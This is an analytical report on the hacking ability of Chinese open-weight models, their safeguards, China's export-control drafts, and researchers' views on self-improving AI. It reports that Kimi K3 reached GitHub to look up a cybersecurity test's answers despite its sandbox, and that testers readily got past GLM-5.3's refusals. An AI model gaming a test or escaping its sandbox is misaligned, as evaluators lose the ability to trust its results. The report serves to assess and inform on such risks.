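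The security firm Irregular got less impressive results from GLM-5.3. It gave the model thirteen scenarios, each requiring an attack with several connected stages, and the model completed three of the scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar test. Irregular isn't neutral either, since it has run evaluations for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

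In a separate test, Irregular measured how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws in open-source code. About 80 percent of the successful runs that the researchers examined had drawn on code the model had memorized, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The model may therefore have been recalling old flaws instead of discovering new ones. If so, its score would exaggerate the danger to software it hasn't memorized, although attackers could still use an old flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

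### How well do the safeguards work?

None of the Chinese models in these tests reliably refused to help with hacking. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used a known jailbreak. But it accepted all ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. Legitimate security testers build exploits too, so a model can't identify an attacker from the task alone.

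Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but this barely hindered the testers.

According to Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Fasano and colleagues still got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts, using simple methods that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Irregular's researchers report that GLM-5.3 refused none of their offensive tasks. These tests provide no evidence that Z.ai's two-week delay made the model safer.

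Refusals have improved since 2025, when DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. But this progress matters less for an open model, because capable users can undo its refusals. Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and found that the model still performed most of its normal tasks. The refusals may discourage a casual user of Z.ai's website, but they offer little protection against an organized criminal group.

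Kimi K3 also looked up the answers to a cybersecurity test when it should have had no way to reach them. The test belonged to the American firm Frontier Security, not the British government, although the firm had built it with AISI's software, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

### Why a lag in months is not a measure of harm

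AISI treats the lag as roughly the time that defenders with access to the best closed models have to fix their systems before attackers can run similar models without safeguards. This is a sensible use of the number, but it doesn't measure how much damage will follow once attackers have those models.

Between June and August, the hacking ability that anyone could download rose sharply, even though the lag behind the frontier hardly changed. CAISI put both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about four months behind. But GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, while GLM-5.3 matched systems from about April, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

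Release dates can distort the lag too. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January but holds it back until April, and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one in July. The measured lag is three months, although the American company had a model that capable six months earlier. If American companies become more cautious about releasing their strongest models, open models will appear to catch up without Chinese laboratories working any faster.

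Testers also compare open models with versions of closed models that attackers can't normally get. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, which ordinary criminals can't do. Before June, the best model they could run privately was a weaker open one, not an unguarded Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 may therefore have been a bigger improvement for them than a four-month lag suggests, but it may have added very little for a state agency with its own tools or a criminal who is good at getting around closed models' safeguards.

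The risk depends as much on the user as on the model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the Mythos capabilities Anthropic announced were achieved by a skilled team with a great deal of computing power. Attackers would need similar expertise and resources to get similar results. He asks whether any groups have the skill, hardware and motive to attack China and lack only a better open model. His answer, "maybe and maybe not", seems fair, and one could ask the same about targets elsewhere.

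A lag also doesn't reflect differences in price. At the developers' advertised rates, one long run on AISI's range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. On short tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI didn't use the developers' services for the open models, so its actual costs may have been different.

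Most crime doesn't require the best model. Saxe argues that no single task limits the criminal economy, but that private agents could change it greatly by helping criminals with many tasks at once. Someone who sends fraudulent emails or sorts through stolen files might gain more from a cheap, mediocre agent than from an expensive, brilliant one. Tests that measure how far a model can get in a difficult attack would miss most of that gain.

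### A worked example of marginal risk

If *N* is the number of attackers and *p* is the share who succeed, the marginal risk of a release is:

(*N* × *p* after the release) − (*N* × *p* without it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers each make one attempt a month, and that 20 of them succeed with existing tools. A new open model raises this to 50 if only the attackers use it, or to 30 if defenders also use it to find and fix flaws.

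| Situation | Attackers | Success rate | Successes | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | – |
| Only attackers use the new model | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 30 |
| Defenders use it too | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 10 |
| Defenders use it, but it attracts 1,000 more attackers | 2,000 | 3% | 60 | 40 |

Defenders' use of the model prevents 20 of the 30 extra successes in the second row, so ignoring defenders would overstate the added risk. If defenders cut the success rate further, to 1 percent, there would be only 10 successes, and the release would have prevented more successful attacks than it caused.

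The last row shows why price matters. Each attacker is no more successful than in the row above, but a cheap model makes crime worthwhile for twice as many people, and the release adds four times as much harm.

The added risk also depends on what other developers release. If a rival would have published an equally good model three months later, the release in the second row adds 30 successes a month for only three months, or 90 in total, because attackers would have had the ability after that anyway. But a developer could use this argument to justify almost any release, and several developers could each cite the others' expected releases to justify their own.

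Nobody knows the values of these numbers, and most pieces of evidence bear on only one of them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already use existing tools to find many of the flaws that models like Mythos find. This suggests that the starting rate isn't zero, and that some of what people attribute to a new model would have happened without it. On Anthropic's second benchmark, GLM-5.2 had no successes and GLM-5.3 had four, which suggests that a release can still add something new on difficult tasks.

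How much defenders gain depends on what they are protecting. A security specialist quoted by SecureWorld expects cheap offensive tools to do the most damage to equipment such as networked cameras, door controls and heating systems. Owners often don't know exactly which devices they have, and they rarely update them. Finding a flaw in an old camera does little for its owner if nobody will install the fix, so the result for such equipment is likely to be closer to 30 extra successes than to 10. A large software company that scans its code every night could be much better off.

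### Attacks on real victims

All the results so far come from controlled tests. Real attacks would be better evidence, but the best-documented ones provide more evidence about closed models than open ones. Saxe cites two accounts by Anthropic, one of "vibe hacking" and one of what it called the first cyber espionage campaign run largely by AI. Both concern people who misused Anthropic's Claude models. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, closed American models carried out the attack, and a Chinese open model helped with the investigation.

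These cases don't show that closed models are more dangerous than open ones, because publicly documented cases will include too few open models even if criminals use them constantly. Anthropic could write about the misuse of Claude because it had records of it, but nobody has such records for private copies of GLM-5.2. An investigator might find traces of a private copy on a seized machine. Otherwise, the victim may see only that an attack was fast or unusually well written.

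The wording of reports can also mislead in the other direction. For example, attackers reportedly used open-source agents against Taiwan's government. That doesn't show they used a Chinese model, because the same agent software usually works with either an American closed model or a Chinese open one. Even if investigators identified a Chinese model, they would still have to work out whether the attackers could have done as much with the tools they already had.

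## What limits on open release are proposed or in force in China?

China hasn't banned developers from publishing the weights of strong models, and it doesn't seem to require a test for catastrophic cyber risk. But since October 16, 2026, developers have had to register certain AI technology exports with the Ministry of Commerce. A draft rule would require a license to publish the largest or highest-ranked models, although the ministry says it would grant these licenses almost automatically.

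| Measure | Status | What it asks of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | In force | Submit test results, mostly about content, before offering a service to the public |
| Pre-export registration | In force since October 16, 2026 | Report listed technologies before transferring or licensing them abroad |
| Revised export catalog | Draft | Get a license for restricted technologies and don't export prohibited ones |
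| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Official guidance | Follow its recommendations voluntarily |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Proposal by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Limit or suspend models that cross set risk levels |

### Filing before a public launch

The duty to file comes from regulations on generative AI services that took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service. The rules clearly apply to chatbots, but it is less clear that they apply to weights posted on Hugging Face, because uploading a file may not count as providing a service. This uncertainty has mattered little so far, since the main developers also run chatbots in China and have to file for those.

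Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described the filing process in *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast. In 2023 some companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. Filing has since become more like registration, though it still takes a lot of staff time. A developer runs tests, sends the results to the CAC and gives it access to the model, but historically hasn't had to hand over the weights. Most of the work concerns political and social content, and Sheehan says the required tests don't cover hacking.

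Developers don't seem to repeat the tests for every release. Sheehan points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba have registered far fewer models than they have put on GitHub and Hugging Face. A new version could therefore be released without a new filing, even if it is much better at hacking than the last one.

The regulator also keeps in touch with companies informally, at one time through weekly meetings. Sheehan thinks it would be self-destructive for a company to release a dramatically stronger model without warning the CAC, and the analyst Kevin Xu says no company in China has released a model without notice or registration. These contacts could stop a release that no rule forbids, but only if the developer notices that its model is dangerous. Lily Ottinger, who has visited laboratories in China, said on ChinaTalk that researchers there plan to make models only as safe as the law requires,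 because they are short of computing power. If her impression is right, few laboratories will run demanding cyber tests until they are required to.

Regulators have started to pay attention to hacking. During a CAC campaign against problems in AI applications, MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code, and Sheehan expects the CAC to add cyber tests to the filing process. But Chinese law still didn't require tests for catastrophic risks such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, according to United Daily News' *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report from September 27.

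The same article describes the new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework as requiring developers to label AI-generated content and get official approval before a public release. The framework isn't binding, so the legal force of these requirements has to come from separate regulations. The framework's first version warned in 2024 that a security flaw in a foundation model carries over to models built on it, which is a different problem from an attacker misusing a model that works as intended.

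### Registering exports

The newer duty comes from Announcement 48 of the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026), issued jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology. It covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A company must register before it transfers ownership of one of these technologies abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry can extend the duty to other cases. The duty also applies to exports that have begun but not finished.

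Registration is meant to show the ministry what companies are exporting and to guard against potential risks, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. It is not the same as a license. A company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, what it is for and how much the export is worth, but the ministry would not learn from this information how well a model can hack.

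Companies clearly have to register when they license weights to a foreign customer. It is less clear whether they have to when they give weights away to everyone, and they must judge for themselves. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release.

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. It is not obvious why DeepSeek needed to register, because none of its models has as many as two trillion weights, the size at which the draft controls would apply. The company may have met another condition, registered a model it hadn't yet published, or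 been cautious.

### The draft export rules

The ministries want to prohibit the export of 6 AI technologies and require licenses for another 17. According to ChinaTalk, the second group includes the weights and other core technology of any large model that meets at least one of these conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.
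- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten.

No released Chinese model had met the first condition by October 20. The most heavily trained ones used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Four models had met the second condition, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. More will meet it if developers keep building larger models, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba is planning models with 5 to 10 trillion weights. But a developer could avoid the second condition by making a model slightly smaller.

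The top-ten condition is much vaguer. The draft names no ranking body, and it counts rankings for overall performance, special skills, worldwide use, training efficiency and safety. A developer could therefore need a license because its model was one of the ten safest in the world. Such a requirement makes sense as a way to keep valuable know-how in China, but not as a way to keep dangerous models away from attackers.

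The draft would also restrict exports of models based on their training data. It would prohibit exporting models trained on "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", two legal categories of sensitive information. The Straits Times describes the two-trillion limit as applying to models trained on important data, but the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats model size and important data as separate conditions. Under the firm's reading, a developer can't avoid the size limit by leaving out important data.

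The ministry's explanation, reported in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), treats restricted models differently depending on how they reach people abroad.

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls on model exports |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | Outside the controls on model exports |
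| From a cloud abroad that the developer owns | License, which may be automatic |
| On a customer's own servers abroad | License |
| By downloading newly published weights | License, almost automatic |
| By downloading weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

Selling a model to a foreign bank to run on its own servers could thus face closer review than publishing the weights for anyone, including that bank, to download. This would make little sense as a way to prevent cyber misuse, but it suits a government that wants to encourage open models and control who buys Chinese technology. ChinaTalk likewise thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly about intellectual property. It adds that companies now have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, because weights already public would be exempt.

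Even if licenses were granted automatically, the government would gain advance notice of each covered release and the ability to start refusing licenses later. The limits may also change, because the ministry says in the explanation, reproduced in full by IT之家 (ITHome), that it will remove technologies from the list as they become outdated.

The parts of the draft that directly address hacking could matter more for open release. The draft would prohibit technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code. It would restrict, rather than prohibit, AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, presumably because defenders need it too. The ministry says non-state attackers could use the prohibited technology against critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems.

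It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that can write malware counts as malicious-code technology. If it does, the draft could stop its developer from publishing the weights at all, because the automatic licenses cover restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. If the ban covers only tools built for attacks on sensitive systems, it would affect few of the models people download. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say a system's actual functions and its intended use both matter, which could support either reading.

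### How developers have responded

Some developers in China have already weakened their models' hacking capabilities. Ding and Anderson reported on November 17, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Tencent had reduced its Hy4 model's cyber functions before release and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba introduced the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

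At an event in Hong Kong that month, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models' cyber ability would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm", and that biological ability would soon follow. He is one of the few model developers in China to say this publicly under his own name. The remark was not a call for closed models, and Tencent responded by weakening a model and still releasing it.

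Removing a skill could protect people better than training a model to refuse, because someone who downloads the weights would have to teach the model that skill from scratch. The protection depends on how thoroughly Tencent and Moonshot removed the skills and how easily others could restore them.

Alibaba's decision is weaker evidence that the draft is changing behavior. The company had kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed earlier in the year, and Webster thinks this was most likely for business reasons. It then went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. Alibaba sells cloud services, so it can earn money from a closed model whatever the government does.

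### Risk thresholds and disclosure

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets two thresholds for each kind of risk, including cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. A yellow line gives early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the developer should not accept. To judge whether a model has crossed either line, the developer considers what it can do, who might misuse it and the setting in which people will use it.

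Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it. Past the yellow line, it should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model. Past the red line, it should suspend deployment, development or both.

The middle level is hard to apply to open-weight models because developers can't control their users. In practice, a developer whose model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks would have to keep the model closed, release it in stages or publish a weaker version. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 resembled a short staged release.

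In tests that accompanied the framework in 2025, none of the models crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Those tests predate GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so they don't show whether either model would cross it. The framework is also voluntary, so no Chinese regulator would punish a developer for ignoring a test result.

Not all developers publish safety test results, either. Only 5 of China's 10 leading AI companies did so between June 2025 and May 2026, according to a Concordia AI count that United Daily News cited from the New York Times. The other five may have tested their models and kept the results private. The count also depends on which companies Concordia AI considered leading and how much a company had to publish to be included. The results of one content test would be much less informative than a report on how a model performed in simulated attacks.

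### What Xi said

Xi Jinping supported both openness and control in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. According to Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, Xi offered four views on AI, the first urging people to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" and the second to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi also called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

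Many people abroad mainly noticed the first view. Webster thinks they misread the speech, because Chinese leaders routinely stress development and security equally and haven't yet decided how to balance them for open models. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates back to a 2017 plan, where it couldn't have referred specifically to the weights of large language models.

ChinaTalk's staff disagreed about whom Xi was trying to persuade. Ottinger suggested that Xi was reassuring researchers in China, who had told her that openness is "in our blood" and who may fear a crackdown like the earlier one on technology companies. Aqib Zakaria thought Xi might be warning labs not to close their models. Jordan Schneider compared the speech to Xi's 2017 speech in Davos, which presented China as open for business shortly before it put economic pressure on South Korea.

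The October draft fits the speech well, since it makes open release easy while giving the government a way to stop it. It also looks milder than what officials were discussing in the summer. Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limits on closed and open models. Park (2026) describes one option that would require a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced technology, and might ban releasing the most sensitive models abroad. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* cites a Financial Times report that officials were considering stopping foreigners from downloading the weights of the best models. Officials may have dropped these ideas after hearing from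 the industry, or they may be keeping them for later.

### Webster's case against predicting a crackdown

Webster notes that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but didn't. He infers that officials found the risks acceptable, given how open models help China's reputation and its companies. He then considers what could change their minds.

He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead China to restrict open release. The strongest models need expensive hardware, and anyone who used one to organize people in China would still have to reach them on closely monitored platforms. A cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason, but China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers, so it is hard to say which new ability would prompt restrictions. A demonstration that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen might also alarm leaders. Even then,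 they could require developers to remove certain information from the training data and still allow open release.

Chinese experts also told Webster that American laboratories are ahead and will probably run into new dangers first, so officials in Beijing may think they can wait and still have time to block the next open release. That would work only if the danger is visible in American models before a Chinese developer publishes a similar one, and a lead of a few months leaves little time to investigate an incident.

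Some events would count against Webster's view, such as a refusal to license an open release or a final rule that bans foreigners from downloading the best models. A serious incident followed by narrower measures would support it. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. A month later, Beijing still had no general ban on open release, which may be a small example of such support. An attack that badly damaged China's own infrastructure would be a much better test.

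### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

In July, four ChinaTalk staff members imagined what would happen if Z.ai built a model called GLM 6 that could hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos. Their article, also titled *China's Mythos Moment*, describes three outcomes. In "let it rip", Z.ai publishes the weights within hours, and regulators tighten the rules only for later models. In the Chinese version of Glasswing, ministries and large state companies get the model first, then trusted private companies, and the public eventually gets a weakened open version. In the "black box", the state keeps the full model for itself.

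| Author | Let it rip (%) | Chinese Glasswing (%) | Black box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20 | 65 | 15 |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Lily Ottinger | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| Irene Zhang | 30 | 25 | 45 |

The averages are 32.5, 45 and 22.5 percent. They come from four colleagues who write about China, not from researchers there, and the guesses predate the October draft.

The "let it rip" scenario would look correct if a developer published a Mythos-level model soon after announcing it, with no government review of its hacking skills. The release of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test, came close to this, though security partners got early access, which slightly resembles the second scenario.

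A Chinese Glasswing would be fairly easy to recognize, because officials or a developer would have to decide which organizations got access first. The weakened models from Tencent and Moonshot resemble the last stage of this scenario, but nobody has reported that ministries received stronger versions. Kevin Xu thinks the American form of the scenario is unlikely in China, because he expects the government to start the program and choose its members, as Anthropic did with Glasswing.

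Ottinger worries mainly about delay in this scenario. No official would want to be blamed for approving a model that attackers later used, so a review meant to last weeks could go on indefinitely. Meanwhile, a developer short of cash would lose sales. Companies might also refuse to share a model with competitors, and nearly every large Chinese technology company is building its own.

The black box is the hardest scenario to check, because a successful secret project would leave few public signs. Zhang points out that China hid its early nuclear weapons program and built secret industrial cities, and that a model is easier to hide than a factory. Staffing would be a problem, since China has few top AI researchers and many have lived abroad. If several well-known researchers stopped publishing or traveling, or a leading laboratory suddenly stopped releasing its best models, that would be some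 evidence for her view. Their absence would be only weak evidence against it, since a successful project would leave few signs anyway.

Zakaria objects that officials would have to recognize an exceptional model before its developer published it, and he doubts that they test models for hacking ability. Zhang replies that regulators probably know more than the formal rules suggest, because they are in regular contact with laboratories. A compulsory cyber test would weaken Zakaria's objection and make the Glasswing scenario more practical.

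How far China is behind the United States could also affect the outcome. Ottinger thinks "let it rip" becomes more likely if American models are far ahead and have caused no disaster, because Beijing would then see little harm in catching up quickly. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese AI policy has moved between control and growth as leaders' view of the country's technological and economic position has changed. Sheehan says that when the government feels confident and doesn't think it needs companies, it tends to impose heavier burdens on them. On both accounts, open release could face tighter limits as Chinese models catch up, even though their success is some of the best publicity for openness.

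Sheehan's forecast has held up best so far. In July he suggested that the Commerce Ministry might put model weights under export control, as it did with recommendation algorithms before the sale of TikTok, mainly to gain a veto over future deals. He doubted that Beijing would restrict open models widely. The October draft matches this forecast almost exactly. Public consultation ended on November 15, and the catalog was still a draft on November 17. If the final version drops the automatic license for open release, or the ministry starts refusing to grant that license, his forecast will look much worse.

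## How do their views compare with those of researchers elsewhere?

Researchers in China and the United States name much the same dangers from advanced AI. They seem to differ more over how soon self-improving AI will arrive and whether to slow development because of it. Many researchers at leading American companies think it is near enough to justify preparing to slow down, while few in China have said so publicly. But academics in the United States and Europe often sound more like the skeptics in China than like researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic, so where researchers work may influence their views as much as which country they are in.

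### What the surveys can compare

Field and colleagues have done some of the most detailed work on what researchers think about RSI. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each. They had invited 182, and they found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. They count only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as frontier companies, which excludes every company in China. Eleven of the interviewees worked, or had worked, at one of those five.

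One interviewee, a professor at a university in China, seems to take RSI seriously. Once AI can carry out whole research projects, the professor expects people to become the bottleneck and companies to try to remove them "by all means". The professor also said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that AI companies in China mainly want to make money from applications. Quoted alone, these remarks could easily be mistaken for the professor's own skepticism.

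Twenty of the 25 people ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 16 expressed skepticism at some point about whether the improvements would compound, so at least 11 did both. Someone can doubt that a runaway process will happen and still consider it one of the worst things that could, so skepticism in China about an intelligence explosion doesn't show that researchers there are unconcerned.

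The best-known regional comparison dates from 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 authors from two machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Respondents from Asia gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Today, by contrast, Americans are usually thought to expect advanced AI sooner. Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they had taken their first degree, so a Tsinghua graduate working in California would have counted as Asian.

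Forecasts have also changed too much since 2016 for the gap found then to reflect current opinion. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, asked in 2022 and 2023 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The year given a 50% chance in the combined forecast moved from 2164 to 2116. That 48-year change is larger than the 2016 difference between Asia and North America, although the questions were not identical.

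The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says 26.2 percent of them, or about 27, were from Asia. Even if all 27 had been a random sample of researchers in China, their answers would have a margin of error of up to 19 percentage points. Playtech gives no figure for China and no results by region, so the poll can't show how Chinese and American researchers differ.

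| Study | Who answered | Relevant finding | Use for comparing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 352 conference authors, 2016 | Even odds of AI outperforming people at every task within 30 years (Asia) or 74 years (North America) | Asia and North America only, and out of date |
| The Decoder, on the AI Impacts survey | 2,778 people from six AI conferences, October 2023 | 70% want more priority for research on reducing AI's risks | None from this worldwide figure |
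| Field and colleagues | 25 researchers, August–September 2025 | 20 rank automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks | Companies and universities, not countries |
| Playtech, on the Cybernews poll | 103 researchers, October 2026 | 39.2% want slower frontier development and 15.7% a temporary halt | None without results by region |

Only the first row compares regions, and figures from different rows aren't directly comparable because the questions differ. For example, Tech Brew (2025) describes a survey in which four in ten researchers said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible. Someone happy with the present pace could also give that answer, so the result isn't equivalent to the Cybernews one, though the two look similar. In Corvino and Li's survey, 35 percent of students supported a six-month pause, compared with 16 percent for a temporary halt in the Cybernews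 poll. This doesn't necessarily mean the students were more cautious, because the Cybernews poll also offered the milder option of slowing down.

Differences between workplaces could also look like differences between countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in both countries 80 percent of company researchers and 40 percent of academics are worried about RSI. If four-fifths of the Americans in a survey work at companies and the rest are academics, 72 percent of them will say they are worried. If only one-fifth of the Chinese respondents work at companies, the figure for China will be 48 percent. The survey would show a 24-point gap even though researchers in the same type of workplace are equally likely to be worried in both countries. Press comparisons can mislead in the same way when they contrast a professor in Beijing with an engineer at OpenAI.

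### Is self-improvement near?

Many Americans at the leading AI companies think AI will soon automate its own development. By August 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement that their employers "could be close to automating AI research", according to Field. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Of the 21 people Field interviewed who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

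The others expected major obstacles. A PhD student argued that current language models can't produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts often can't recognize such ideas in advance. François Chollet, a prominent AI researcher formerly at Google, has argued since 2017 that an intelligence explosion is implausible. Interviewees with experience of Germany and the United Kingdom described skepticism there too, and one contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset".

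Opinion in China also varies widely. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai expect rapid progress, but Jie Cai of Tsinghua, who studies AI safety and how people use computers, thinks AI is still at a very early stage. His remark comes from the Azerbaijani news site Minval's Russian-language summary of a New York Times report, so the wording has been translated at least once.

Companies in the two countries may agree more about RSI itself than about how quickly it would speed up. Chan says that Chinese companies are also working on RSI, but that they expect takeoff to be distant because they have limited computing power and are progressing more slowly.

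Older evidence may also make the difference look larger than it is. In *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Brian Tse of Concordia AI said that companies and policymakers in China talked much less about AGI timelines than people in the West. He said this before Tang and others in China began using the term RSI.

 Americans probably do expect RSI sooner on average, but the two groups overlap considerably, and nobody has measured the gap well.

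### Is it dangerous?

In the Cybernews poll, 30.4 percent of researchers thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3 percent thought it somewhat plausible, and 7.8 percent ruled it out. Playtech also reports that 37.9 percent considered human misuse the greatest danger of the next ten years, while 20.4 percent chose AI that pursues goals its designers didn't intend.

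People are less likely to mention extinction if nobody prompts them. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers at University College London describe asking more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" They concluded that it mostly wasn't the existential threat. Someone can find a catastrophe plausible when a pollster describes it and still worry more about something else. The engineers in China who made light of the apocalypse to Mint may therefore be closer to researchers worldwide than to the most alarmed Americans.

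The most alarmed Americans use stronger language than most researchers in China. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". But Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen's 2021 warning about AGI is about as stark. Some academics in Field's study had hardly thought about the subject.

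### Should developers slow down?

Researchers in China and the United States differ most visibly on whether to slow AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Most of the researchers in China who have responded publicly to calls for a slowdown opposed them.

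The American statement with 1,224 signatures is weaker evidence of this difference than it appears. Its signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Someone could sign it because they want the option of slowing down later. A researcher in Beijing might share that wish but would have little reason to petition the US government, so the list doesn't measure how many people in China agree.

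Americans also disagree about limits. One interviewee at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that a fixed threshold could do harm by banning useful progress, and would probably look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Gao Wen similarly objects to holding AI back over any single worry. Another American interviewee preferred mandatory reporting to hard red lines, and Gong Ke wants mandatory reporting of incidents. Chinese and American supporters of mandatory reporting may therefore agree more with each other than with compatriots who want a general slowdown.

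The Cybernews results suggest that slowing down is popular among researchers elsewhere, although a quarter of those polled wanted to keep the current pace. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping. That matches the Cybernews figures if those who want a slower pace and those who want a temporary halt are counted together. Because there were only 103 respondents, the true share could easily be below half.

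### Should they publish the weights?

Most people at Chinese laboratories who speak publicly about open release support it. Opinion is more visibly split in the United States, where people at Anthropic and Hugging Face, for example, disagree.

Field's interviews offer a limited comparison. Of the 20 people who clearly discussed what companies would do with models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and four expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was that a published model could help rivals catch up. In six interviews, people mentioned the danger of letting the abilities spread. These answers are predictions, and someone who expects companies to keep models internal may still oppose it. One interviewee called internal-only use "a big risk factor" because outsiders would know less about it.

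Researchers in the two countries are also judging different releases. A Chinese developer usually publishes a model that trails the best closed ones by several months, while OpenAI or Anthropic would be publishing a frontier model. Someone who cares about marginal risk could support releasing GLM-5.2 and oppose releasing Mythos without contradiction. If Chinese models catch up, supporters of openness in China will face the harder question of whether to release frontier models openly.

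Tse supports openness, saying it has "tremendous benefits" for safety and innovation. But he told The Cognitive Revolution that the science of managing its risks was at an early stage, and discussed removing hazardous knowledge from training data, a technique British researchers had already proposed. Safety specialists in the two countries seem to agree more on this question than their most prominent companies do.

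### Are Chinese models too weak to cause alarm?

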